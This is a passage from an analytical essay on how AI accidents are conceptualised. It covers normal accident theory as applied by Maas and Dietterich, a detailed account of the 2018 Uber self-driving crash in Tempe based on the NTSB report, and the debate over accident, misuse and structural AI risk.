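Competition limits a firm's choice to loosen coupling, as Maas says. A trader who waits ten seconds to check every trade will lose money to one who doesn't. An exchange or a regulator can remove the faster trader's advantage by requiring everyone to wait. The history of the Flash Crash suggests that coupling can be difficult for any one firm to loosen but fairly easy for whoever sets the rules.

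Maas adds that safety measures can create new dangers, as the firms' trading pauses did. He also warns that people come to trust automatic systems too much. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down, and operators who were supposed to check the system's requests approved them out of habit. So adding a person to the sequence creates slack only if that person has the time and confidence to disagree with the system.

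When safety conflicts with other goals, developers under pressure may not report small anomalies, and companies may hide incidents for fear of revealing how their systems work. These dangers fit the theories of Vaughan and Reason better than Perrow's. Perrow claimed that some systems would have accidents even if everyone tried hard to prevent them. If an AI accident happens because a manager ignored a warning to meet a deadline, a better manager could have prevented it.

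Maas's examples mix the two in the same way. He lists *Challenger* and *Columbia* among the disasters that people have explained with normal accident theory, and cites Perrow's 1984 book for them, though it appeared two years before *Challenger* was lost and nineteen before *Columbia*. Perrow later excluded *Challenger* because he blamed its managers. Other writers had applied the theory to *Challenger*, so Maas's sentence is defensible. But once avoidable mistakes count as normal accidents, the argument for inevitability appears to cover them too.

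### Inevitable, with remedies

Maas tells regulators to treat normal accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability". He then recommends ways to make them less likely:

- reduce the coupling or the opacity of AI systems wherever possible
- limit a system's speed or autonomy when it operates outside its intended environment
- encourage organizations to share incident reports and good practice
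- use varied AI designs, so that one flaw does not affect them all
- support research on explainable AI and on AI safety in general.

He also advises against relying only on a human supervisor, who may simply end up taking the blame. He calls these ideas largely speculative.

The two positions are compatible if "inevitable" applies only to systems that stay as they are, which is how Perrow meant it. Maas even suggests that AI is easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant. But then the conclusion should be that accidents are inevitable in *some arrangements* of AI systems, and regulators need to know which ones. Elsewhere, Maas writes more cautiously that many systems are likely to have "at least some propensity" to normal accidents. That claim is much easier to defend, and it is consistent with the remedies.

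His comparison with nuclear power and aviation is a guess, since he does not measure complexity or coupling in any AI system. The argument seems most promising for groups of AI agents that act on each other's messages. One mistaken message could spread through such a group much as a falling price spread through the market.

A high failure rate in a group of agents would not be enough to show that system accidents occur. Suppose ten agents work in sequence, each does its part correctly 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The group succeeds in only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of its attempts, but these are component failures that follow one another in a predictable way. To find system accidents, an experimenter would have to give the same agents the same work separately and together, and look for failures that occur only in the group and that the separate error rates do not predict.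 The experimenter could then add slack, for example by making agents wait for approval before they act on each other's messages. If those failures became rarer, that would support Maas's argument about coupling.

### People and AI as one reliable organization

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same literature in the same year. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he starts from Perrow's claim that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems, though he leaves out tight coupling, the theory's other condition. He then turns to the high-reliability researchers, who studied organizations that seemed to avoid such accidents, and argues that an AI system and the people who use it must together work like one of these organizations.

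Dietterich takes five habits from a 1999 review of that research by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. Reliable organizations study their failures and near misses, and treat a long run without any as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They seek several interpretations of an event before settling on one. A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what is happening. Teams practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm, whatever their rank.

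He proposes building these habits into the software as well. An AI system should monitor itself and the people around it for anomalies, and pass problems to a person with the right expertise when necessary. It should also combine several different models, so that one model's error is less likely to decide the outcome. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes, and models trained on the same data may well fail together, as the two O-rings did in the cold.

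Dietterich also thinks nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot reach high reliability. His example is face recognition by the police in South Wales. Over 15 public events, the system helped them catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. He believes the police could use it safely if officers check every alarm and keep their list of wanted people up to date. But an American officer with the same technology in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, would have no time to check an alarm.

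This example separates opacity from coupling better than Maas's argument does. The recognition software could be identical in both places, just as hard to interpret and just as often wrong, but people would have different amounts of time between the alarm and the decision. Before approving a use, regulators could ask whether anyone would be able to catch an error before it did harm.

His last proposal is riskier. He would have AI systems monitor their human colleagues for overconfidence, complacency and even "bullheadedness", and give them the power to halt operations when they find it. Halting is safe for some kinds of work, but during the Flash Crash, the firms that halted their trading left the market without buyers. A control room crew might also be no better off if the software mistook their urgency for stubbornness and stopped them in the middle of an emergency.

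Dietterich's approach also assumes that there is an organization to improve. A hospital or a police force can train its staff, record near misses and decide who may stop the work. The firms trading on 6 May had no common management, and each had reasons to keep its methods secret. Even if every firm had been highly reliable, each might still have withdrawn from the market at 2:45 to protect itself.

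## Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe, 2018: one crash, three explanations

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber, the ride-hailing company, hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) names her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake, but nobody caught its errors in time. Dietterich's plan for safe AI depended on people catching such errors.

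Most of what is publicly known about the crash comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents to prevent further ones, and it does not assign legal blame.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a test route and was travelling at about 44 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, where signs directed pedestrians to a crosswalk 380 feet away. A decorative brick path made the median look like a place to cross.

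Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, based on the usual goal of that class and the object's previous positions. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its previous positions and started again. In Herzberg's case, this happened repeatedly:

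| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
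| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

The software did not brake because Uber had limited what it could do in an emergency. It could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second per second, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software did nothing for one second. Uber's engineers had added the delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. If the car still could not avoid the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking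 hard to make the impact less severe.

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. Judging by the speeds the car recorded, it was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. At 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, the distance it needed to stop at its braking limit was

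$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}.$$

The limit on how quickly braking could build up made this worse. A rough calculation suggests that if the software had started braking immediately within both limits, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. After the crash Uber removed the delay and let the braking build up four times as fast, but even with those settings the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. To avoid hitting her, the software would have had to predict earlier that she would cross.

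### The safeguards around the software

The Volvo came with a system that warned the driver about pedestrians and braked automatically. Uber had this system switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research group, Thatcham Research, tested a standard Volvo on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority, so that both systems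 could stay on.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the car's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone, placed at the bottom of the centre console. She was looking down there for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed that she hadn't.

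Uber prohibited operators from using phones and filmed them with a camera in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

Nobody outside the company was checking either. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission or submit a safety plan if a person was in the car. California required a permit, and 62 developers had one. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety assessments, but only 16 had done so by the time of the NTSB's report. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but 20 months later other companies could still test there as Uber had done.

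### Explanation one: the software

A machine learning researcher might say that Herzberg died because the software had no good way to handle a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross there only by tracking their movement and consistently classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber later changed its software to include crossing outside a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals, and to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed. In a simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that better software would have been enough to prevent the crash, but Uber ran the simulation itself, six months later, on a case its engineers already knew.

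The crash may not have been an accident under the main definition in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which covers only errors specific to machine learning. The changing classifications may well have come from a learned model, but the braking delay and the rule about discarding positions were design decisions that engineers could have made in ordinary software. The crash better fits the broader definition in the paper's abstract, under which poor design is enough.

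The paper's overview requires the harm to be unexpected, which is harder to argue. Uber's operators regularly met jaywalking pedestrians on test drives and trained with motorized dummies that simulated them, but Uber had not prepared its software for this hazard.

### Explanation two: the organization

The NTSB expected software in development to make mistakes, and thought the danger of those mistakes depended on the other protections around the software. This is close to Reason's picture of an organization with several layers of defence. The operator's use of her phone was an active failure, while the unwatched recordings and the missing second operator were latent conditions.

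Uber had understandable reasons for most of its decisions. It switched off Volvo's braking system because of the radar conflict, delayed its own braking because of false alarms, and removed the second operator because the tablet made the work easier. But each of these decisions made Uber rely more on one person paying attention.

Researchers have found that people watching a machine are worse at noticing its failures when failures are rare. They call this inattention automation complacency. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and each uneventful trip would have made it seem safer to look away.

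Nobody at Uber's self-driving unit had the sole job of considering these risks. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

Vaughan's normalization of deviance fits this case only partly. NASA's engineers examined the warning signs before accepting them, whereas Uber's managers mostly failed to look for any. When they caught someone using a phone, they fired or retrained them. The managers also had few warnings from earlier crashes. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that had happened while the software was driving, another vehicle hit Uber's car in 33.

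One weakness of the organizational explanation is that other companies may have had similar faults without killing anyone, a problem that Perrow and Reason both noticed in accident investigations. The NTSB did not systematically compare Uber with other companies. Its case is still fairly strong, because estimates of what an attentive driver or Volvo's braking system would have done give separate reasons to think the missing protections mattered.

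### Explanation three: an unanticipated interaction

The crash has some features of Perrow's system accidents, because several things went wrong at once and there was very little time to respond. The conflict between the two radars is also the kind of hidden connection that Perrow worried about, but the engineers had found it and switched one system off.

The rest of the sequence is easy to understand. Uber relied on the operator to brake if the software failed. The software failed while the operator wasn't watching, and the car hit the pedestrian. Engineers could have foreseen this possibility before the first test drive, which makes it a component failure accident in Perrow's terms, even though more than one component failed.

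The case for a system accident would depend on what different groups at Uber assumed about each other. Perhaps the engineers who limited the braking assumed that operators would be attentive, while the managers who removed the second operator assumed that the car would rarely need help. Each decision would then have made the other more dangerous without either group noticing, as with the decisions that led to the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. But the NTSB did not document what each group assumed, and a single meeting between them could have revealed the problem. Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, the operator was not confused by misleading instruments. Streetlights lit the road, and she would have had a clear view of Herzberg if she had looked up.

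Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the crash "was not an accident", because accidents are unpredictable and this sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". He was using "accident" in the sense that the *British Medical Journal* had objected to. His colleagues evidently used it differently, since the report's cover reads "Highway Accident Report".

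### The official cause and two versions of it

The NTSB divided its conclusion into a probable cause and two groups of contributing factors:

- The probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone".
- Uber contributed through "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and a lack of ways to deal with automation complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".
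- Two further factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department had provided "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

The software's errors do not appear in this statement by name. They come in only indirectly, through Uber's failure to assess the risks.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper from 2020, says the NTSB declared the "official cause" to be Uber's inadequate safety culture. In fact, the NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The mistake is understandable, since the NTSB traced everything Uber contributed to the crash back to its safety culture and said its investigation had focused on that culture. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), a later book chapter, describes the operator's role as the probable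 cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors.

Raji and Dobbe also attribute the crash mainly to people's failure to engage with a safety feature rather than to how the feature worked. The NTSB blamed both. It found that Uber had made its tests riskier by preventing the software from braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a different account in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), published nine months before the NTSB finished its report. They wanted policymakers to consider the pressures on developers as well as accidents and misuse. They write that engineers turned off the emergency brake for fear that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. In their account, the engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering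 whether to cut the self-driving unit.

The NTSB mentions neither motive. It gives technical reasons for the braking decisions: false alarms, the radar conflict, and brakes that could not prioritize between commands. Zwetsloot and Dafoe may still be right, since an engineer can worry about false alarms partly because they look bad in a demonstration, but the NTSB's report isn't evidence for this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also treat two braking systems as one. Volvo's system was off, while Uber's was on but limited, and by the time Uber's software recognized the emergency, it was too late to avoid hitting Herzberg within those limits.

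### What Raji and Dobbe wanted to change

Raji and Dobbe looked for real cases that fitted three of the five problems in the 2016 paper. They wanted to know whether these categories help people understand how AI systems fail in practice.

Raji and Dobbe used Uber and Tesla as examples of unsafe exploration, in which a system causes harm while it is learning. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when his car, which was on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the highway. The car had not recognized the truck, and the driver did not intervene. The NTSB found that he had relied too much on the automation, and that monitoring his contact with the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep him engaged. Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on the public, so failures were to be expected and what mattered was how well the companies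 had prepared for them.

Their example of scalable oversight was a cancer treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept it from using patient records, so its recommendations came from medical guidelines and journal articles and were often too general to be useful. When a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers, the system did not change its recommendations because the evidence included only four lung cancer patients. The project ended without doctors using the system on actual patients.

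Raji and Dobbe drew three lessons from these cases:

1. Researchers should study mistakes in building and maintaining a system as well as flaws in its theoretical design.
2. They should develop their categories from real cases.
3. They should consider everyone whom a system affects, and not only whether it does what its designers intended.

Their third lesson matters most for the definition of an accident. The 2016 paper compares a system's behaviour with its designer's intentions, but Herzberg had no say in Uber's intentions. A company could build a system that behaved exactly as intended and still harmed people.

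Amodei and colleagues' stated aim was to identify the remaining challenges in reducing accident risk in modern machine learning systems, and they never claimed to explain every AI failure. A list of research problems for programmers can be useful even if it leaves out staffing and state law. The Tempe crash partly supports this, since Uber's revised software would apparently have prevented it even with an inattentive operator.

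Some of Raji and Dobbe's cases also fit the categories badly. Uber's car was collecting data for its engineers, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it was experimenting while it drove, as an exploring agent does. Raji and Dobbe cite a lawsuit over Netflix's release of customer data as an example of a side effect, but Amodei and colleagues had treated privacy as a separate subject.

The reply is a weaker defense of the paper's use of the word "accident". A reader who took its definition as complete would look for the cause of the Tempe crash in the software and miss the decision to remove the second operator. Raji and Dobbe were right that the paper's categories cannot explain a crash like this by themselves, though the paper did not claim that they could.

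### Where the system ends

Dobbe's chapter applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson's work on system safety to AI. In brief, they are:

1. Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. Accidents involve the whole sociotechnical system, and a simple chain of events cannot describe them.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk.
4. Operators' errors are a product of the environment in which they work.
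5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe.
6. Systems tend to drift towards greater risk, and managers can predict and prevent this.
7. Blame gets in the way of safety.

For the third lesson, Dobbe uses Leveson's idea of a controller, which can be a person, a program or both. A controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the process it controls, and an accurate model of that process. Uber's software fell short on at least three of these. It could not brake at full strength, it discarded its observations of Herzberg's movement, and its model of the road did not include people crossing away from a crosswalk.

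Dobbe uses the Tempe crash to illustrate the fourth lesson. He doesn't excuse the operator, but he argues that Uber should have designed her work so that a mistake was less likely and less harmful. He cites three of Leveson's principles. Designers should provide more than one way to keep the system safe, give operators enough time and information to act in small steps, and make errors visible before they do damage. Uber had removed the alternatives to relying on the operator, and its alarm left her a fifth of a second to react.

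These lessons depend on what counts as the system. If it is only the software, the crash was a failure to classify and predict. If it includes the operator, it was also a failure of attention. Adding the company brings in the missing safety staff and unwatched recordings, and adding the state brings in the lack of any review.

Dobbe suggests that designers draw the system's boundary to include the conditions for accidents that they have some control over. In his example, police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than the crime there justifies. Records of those arrests can bias the predictions of crime-prediction software too, so its designers should treat police practices as part of the system. Designers cannot control everything, so he wants regulators and other institutions to be responsible for the remaining hazards.

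This approach is useful for prevention. Uber's engineers could have made the alarm sound earlier, its managers could have put a second person back in the car, and Arizona could have asked for a safety plan. But the approach draws a different boundary for each of them, so it doesn't identify a single cause of the crash. Moving the boundary from the plant to the industry made Three Mile Island look less like a system accident. At Tempe, the choice of boundary changes who could have acted, but somebody could have foreseen the hazard at every level.

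Prosecutors charged only the car's operator. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

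## Accident, misuse and structure: how AI risks were sorted after 2016

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Tempe crash to criticize the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse, which they called "a prevailing approach in the field". In this scheme, an accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, and misuse happens when someone uses a system to do wrong. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is an accident, and forging a video of a politician is misuse. Later writers replaced this division with longer lists and disagreed about what to put under "accident".

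### Where the pair came from

The pairing of accident with misuse slightly predates *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, warned of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its explanation of a donation to AI research. GiveWell was then running the Open Philanthropy Project, which later became a separate funder. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early write-up, uses the same phrase and gives examples of both. A government might use AI for social control, or someone might create a very powerful AI agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests. The write-up also mentions the Flash Crash as a case in which people delegated tasks to opaque programs and did not anticipate the consequences.

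The write-up includes one danger that fits neither "accident" nor "misuse" well. If a country expected a rival to gain a military advantage from AI, that expectation alone could upset nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, who was advising the funder and later became first author of *Concrete Problems*, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. So at least one of the people who made "accident" a standard term already knew of a major risk that the two terms didn't cover well.

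Karnofsky's May 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sorted the risks into misuse risks, accident risks and "other risks". He thought accidents could come from a mismatch between the goals programmers intend and the goals they write down, from a system's failure to notice that its circumstances have changed, or from other technical problems. The "other risks" included job losses from automation. His organization was less likely to work on these risks because he expected them to develop gradually and do less damage, and thought they already got more attention from others. He also warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might not take enough precautions, but he treated this as making accidents more likely, not as a separate class of risk.

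Amodei and colleagues released their paper the following month. Karnofsky recommended it to his readers, and disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. The two groups had so much contact that it is hard to tell who took the word "accident" from whom. But they used it on such different scales that "accident risk" in 2016 could mean anything from a broken vase to a global catastrophe. Karnofsky was mainly worried about accidents that could become catastrophes, and did not think the AI of 2016 could cause one. Amodei and colleagues considered small accidents "a very concrete threat" and found the risk of larger ones harder to gauge.

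Open Philanthropy's own staff used different terms at different times. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the funder's programme officer for the subject, divided the field into misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which concern how powerful actors will react to advanced AI. His "misalignment" covers most of what Karnofsky had called accidents. A later Open Philanthropy page used the older terms again and named the third group, listing "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects".

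### What Georgetown counted as an accident

The longest treatment of the term for policymakers is by Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They never define an AI accident in a single sentence. They contrast "unintended, accidental AI disasters" with intentional misuse, and then explain accidents through three kinds of failure, which they took from researchers at DeepMind:

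- In a robustness failure, unusual inputs make the system malfunction.
- In a specification failure, the system tries to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted.
- In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is running.

Arnold and Toner illustrate these with invented scenarios, including two blackouts at the same electricity company. In one, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. The data shows far too much electricity on the grid, so the company's software shuts down several power plants. This is a robustness failure. A year later, after the company has improved its software, a heatwave sends prices soaring. The software repeatedly speeds up and slows down the turbines to earn as much as possible, and dozens break because its objective doesn't account for wear on the equipment. This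 is a specification failure, like the robot's broken vase.

Arnold and Toner's category of accident is broader than the one in *Concrete Problems*. They count racial and gender discrimination by machine learning software as an accident, while Amodei and colleagues had listed fairness as a separate subject. They also include a scenario where insurgents paint patterns on school buses so that an air force's targeting software mistakes them for enemy vehicles. Amodei and colleagues would have called this a security problem, but Arnold and Toner treat it as a robustness failure because the software misclassified its input. The insurgents intended the bombing, however, so it is an accident only from the air force's point of view.

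Another scenario is close to a system accident. A windstorm damages several sensors at a chemical plant, and the control software keeps reporting that the exhaust vents can safely stay open. Elsewhere in the plant, managers start an unscheduled production run for an impatient customer, and lethal gas escapes through the vents. Arnold and Toner also classify this as a robustness failure, because the software received bad data. Perrow would have been more interested in how the storm, the open vents and the urgent order combined. The same accident could have happened with an ordinary gauge in place of the learning system.

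Arnold and Toner discuss the wider causes of accidents as risk factors. Two of these, system complexity and systems that operate too fast for people to intervene, resemble Perrow's two conditions. Another is competitive pressure, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with no machine learning in it, which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with an Airbus model. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people. Arnold and Toner also accept that an accident may be foreseeable, writing that people sometimes dismiss known risks and that even the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters can look predictable in retrospect.

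### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that "accident" and "misuse" tend to draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the system that went wrong or the person who misused a technology. Policymakers who think this way will write ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culprits. They may overlook earlier steps where they could have done more.

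Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, the European powers depended on interlocking railway schedules, so a government had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

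They call their alternative a structural perspective, which looks at the environment people act in and the incentives they face rather than the conduct of any one person. To distinguish it from the accident and misuse perspectives, they ask what would happen if a single actor behaved differently. The accident and misuse perspectives assume that a more careful engineer or a thwarted criminal would make harm much less likely, while the structural perspective assumes that the risk would often hardly change. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

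Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose ten firms are racing to release similar products. Each has cut its testing short and so has a 10% chance of a serious accident this year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Suppose ten firms are racing to release products, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing an accident. The chance of at least one accident is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If one firm eliminates its own risk, the chance falls only to $1 - 0.9^{9}$, or about 61%. If a regulator makes all ten firms test properly, and this halves each firm's risk, it falls to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Each accident would still be explained by one firm's code or procedures, but the risk is structural because the race gives every firm the same reason to skip tests.

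Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider how AI and structure may affect each other. AI may change people's incentives. For example, if AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a country might fear losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack. In a crisis it would then be under pressure to escalate first, even if nobody used an AI system in the fighting. Existing incentives may also affect how people build AI, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain the Tempe crash.

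The Tempe crash is not a strong example by their own test. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and so would Volvo's braking system if Uber had left it on. Incentives may explain why Uber lacked these protections, but a change in Uber's conduct alone would have been enough to prevent the crash. The Flash Crash fits better. Many firms used selling rules like the fund company's, so another firm could have set off a similar crash on another day even if that company had sold its contracts more slowly.

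The objection also applies better to writing about AI than to the study of accidents in general. Reason and Vaughan had already traced accidents to decisions made many years earlier by people far from the machinery, and Perrow wanted to change companies' incentives by making them bear the full cost of their accidents. They used the word "accident" for all of this. If AI researchers had adopted this broader meaning, they would have had less need for a third term.

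They might still have needed one for competition between countries. A national government can regulate its airlines and nuclear plants, but, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, no legitimate authority stands above governments. They quote Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the extra speed. They suggest that countries can sometimes escape such traps by agreement, as with the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer.

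This use of "structure" is easily confused with Perrow's idea that accidents come from the structure of a system, by which he meant the complexity and coupling inside a plant. A monopoly can run a plant that is prone to system accidents, and firms that race to sell a simple, loosely coupled product may create a structural risk without any risk of a system accident.

The term "structural risk" caught on quickly. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an article on European law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks as the risks organizations need to manage, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the third.

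### Second thoughts about structural risk

Writers soon disagreed about whether "structural risk" named a type of risk or a way of looking at any risk. In 2022 Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone tried to settle this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They argued that structure is primarily a perspective, which involves asking what incentives made a harmful action more likely, even for competent and well-meaning people. In their view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, because anyone can examine any risk this way.

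Clarke and Whittlestone still thought that the perspective revealed two useful groups of risks. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as a firm trading safety for performance because its rivals do. The second is risks that do not look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as a nuclear war starting because AI has undermined deterrence. Both groups can overlap with accidents and misuse. For example, misuse has a structural cause if a company publishes a model to improve its reputation and a propagandist then uses the model to spread false stories.

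When a commenter complained that the post still relied too heavily on the accident and misuse labels, Clarke replied that he now thought the scheme mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". In his view, things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk an accident if it were mostly due to incompetence, misuse if mostly due to bad intentions, and structural if mostly due to incentives, but he did not think it was clear what "mostly" meant.

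Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, still treats structural risks as a separate class, and divides them into those that start with social structures, those that start with AI systems, and feedback loops between the two. An example of the first kind starts with the custom among software developers of publishing their work freely, which might lead a country to build a published model into its defences without knowing that the model has a serious flaw. Kilian admits that deciding where a risk starts is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

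Kilian also cites Clarke as one of the researchers who think most AI risks are inherently structural, although Clarke and Whittlestone had written that it made no sense to discuss what proportion are. Kilian thinks accidents and misuse mostly have underlying structural causes. This is compatible with Clarke and Whittlestone's view, but it is a claim about what causes risks and does not provide a way to sort them.

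### Does the word excuse anyone?

In January 2023, the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the two categories misrepresent existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulators stopped them, as he thought they would with any technology whose harms fall on other people. Calling a resulting disaster an accident, he argued, would absolve people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse would suggest that they had wanted it to happen. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit, and neither category describes them.

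Several researchers who replied understood the word differently. John Wentworth wrote that he usually associated "accident" with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which is how he thought industrial accidents generally work. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes noted that President Carter set up a commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island", and that it assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, mentioned Nancy Leveson's definition of an accident as an unplanned and undesired loss, which implies nothing about fault.

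Olivier Coutu took Krueger's side. He said that people who work in road safety are giving up the word "accident", and that a child who breaks a vase through carelessness says "it was an accident" to avoid blame. Byrnes replied that the parents would probably answer "you should have been more careful", accepting that the child had not meant to break the vase but still blaming the child.

Evidence about ordinary usage gives each side some support. Most people in Girasek's telephone survey thought accidents were unpredictable, as Krueger feared his readers would assume, but even more thought they were preventable, and neither answer was about blame.

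People called both Three Mile Island and the Tempe crash accidents and still found someone to blame, which supports Byrnes on the meaning of the word. But the blame fell most heavily on those closest to each event. Carter's commission put the actions of operators and supervisors first among the causes of Three Mile Island, and prosecutors charged only the operator after the Tempe crash. This supports Krueger's worry, which was about people further away, such as the executives who decide when to release a product.

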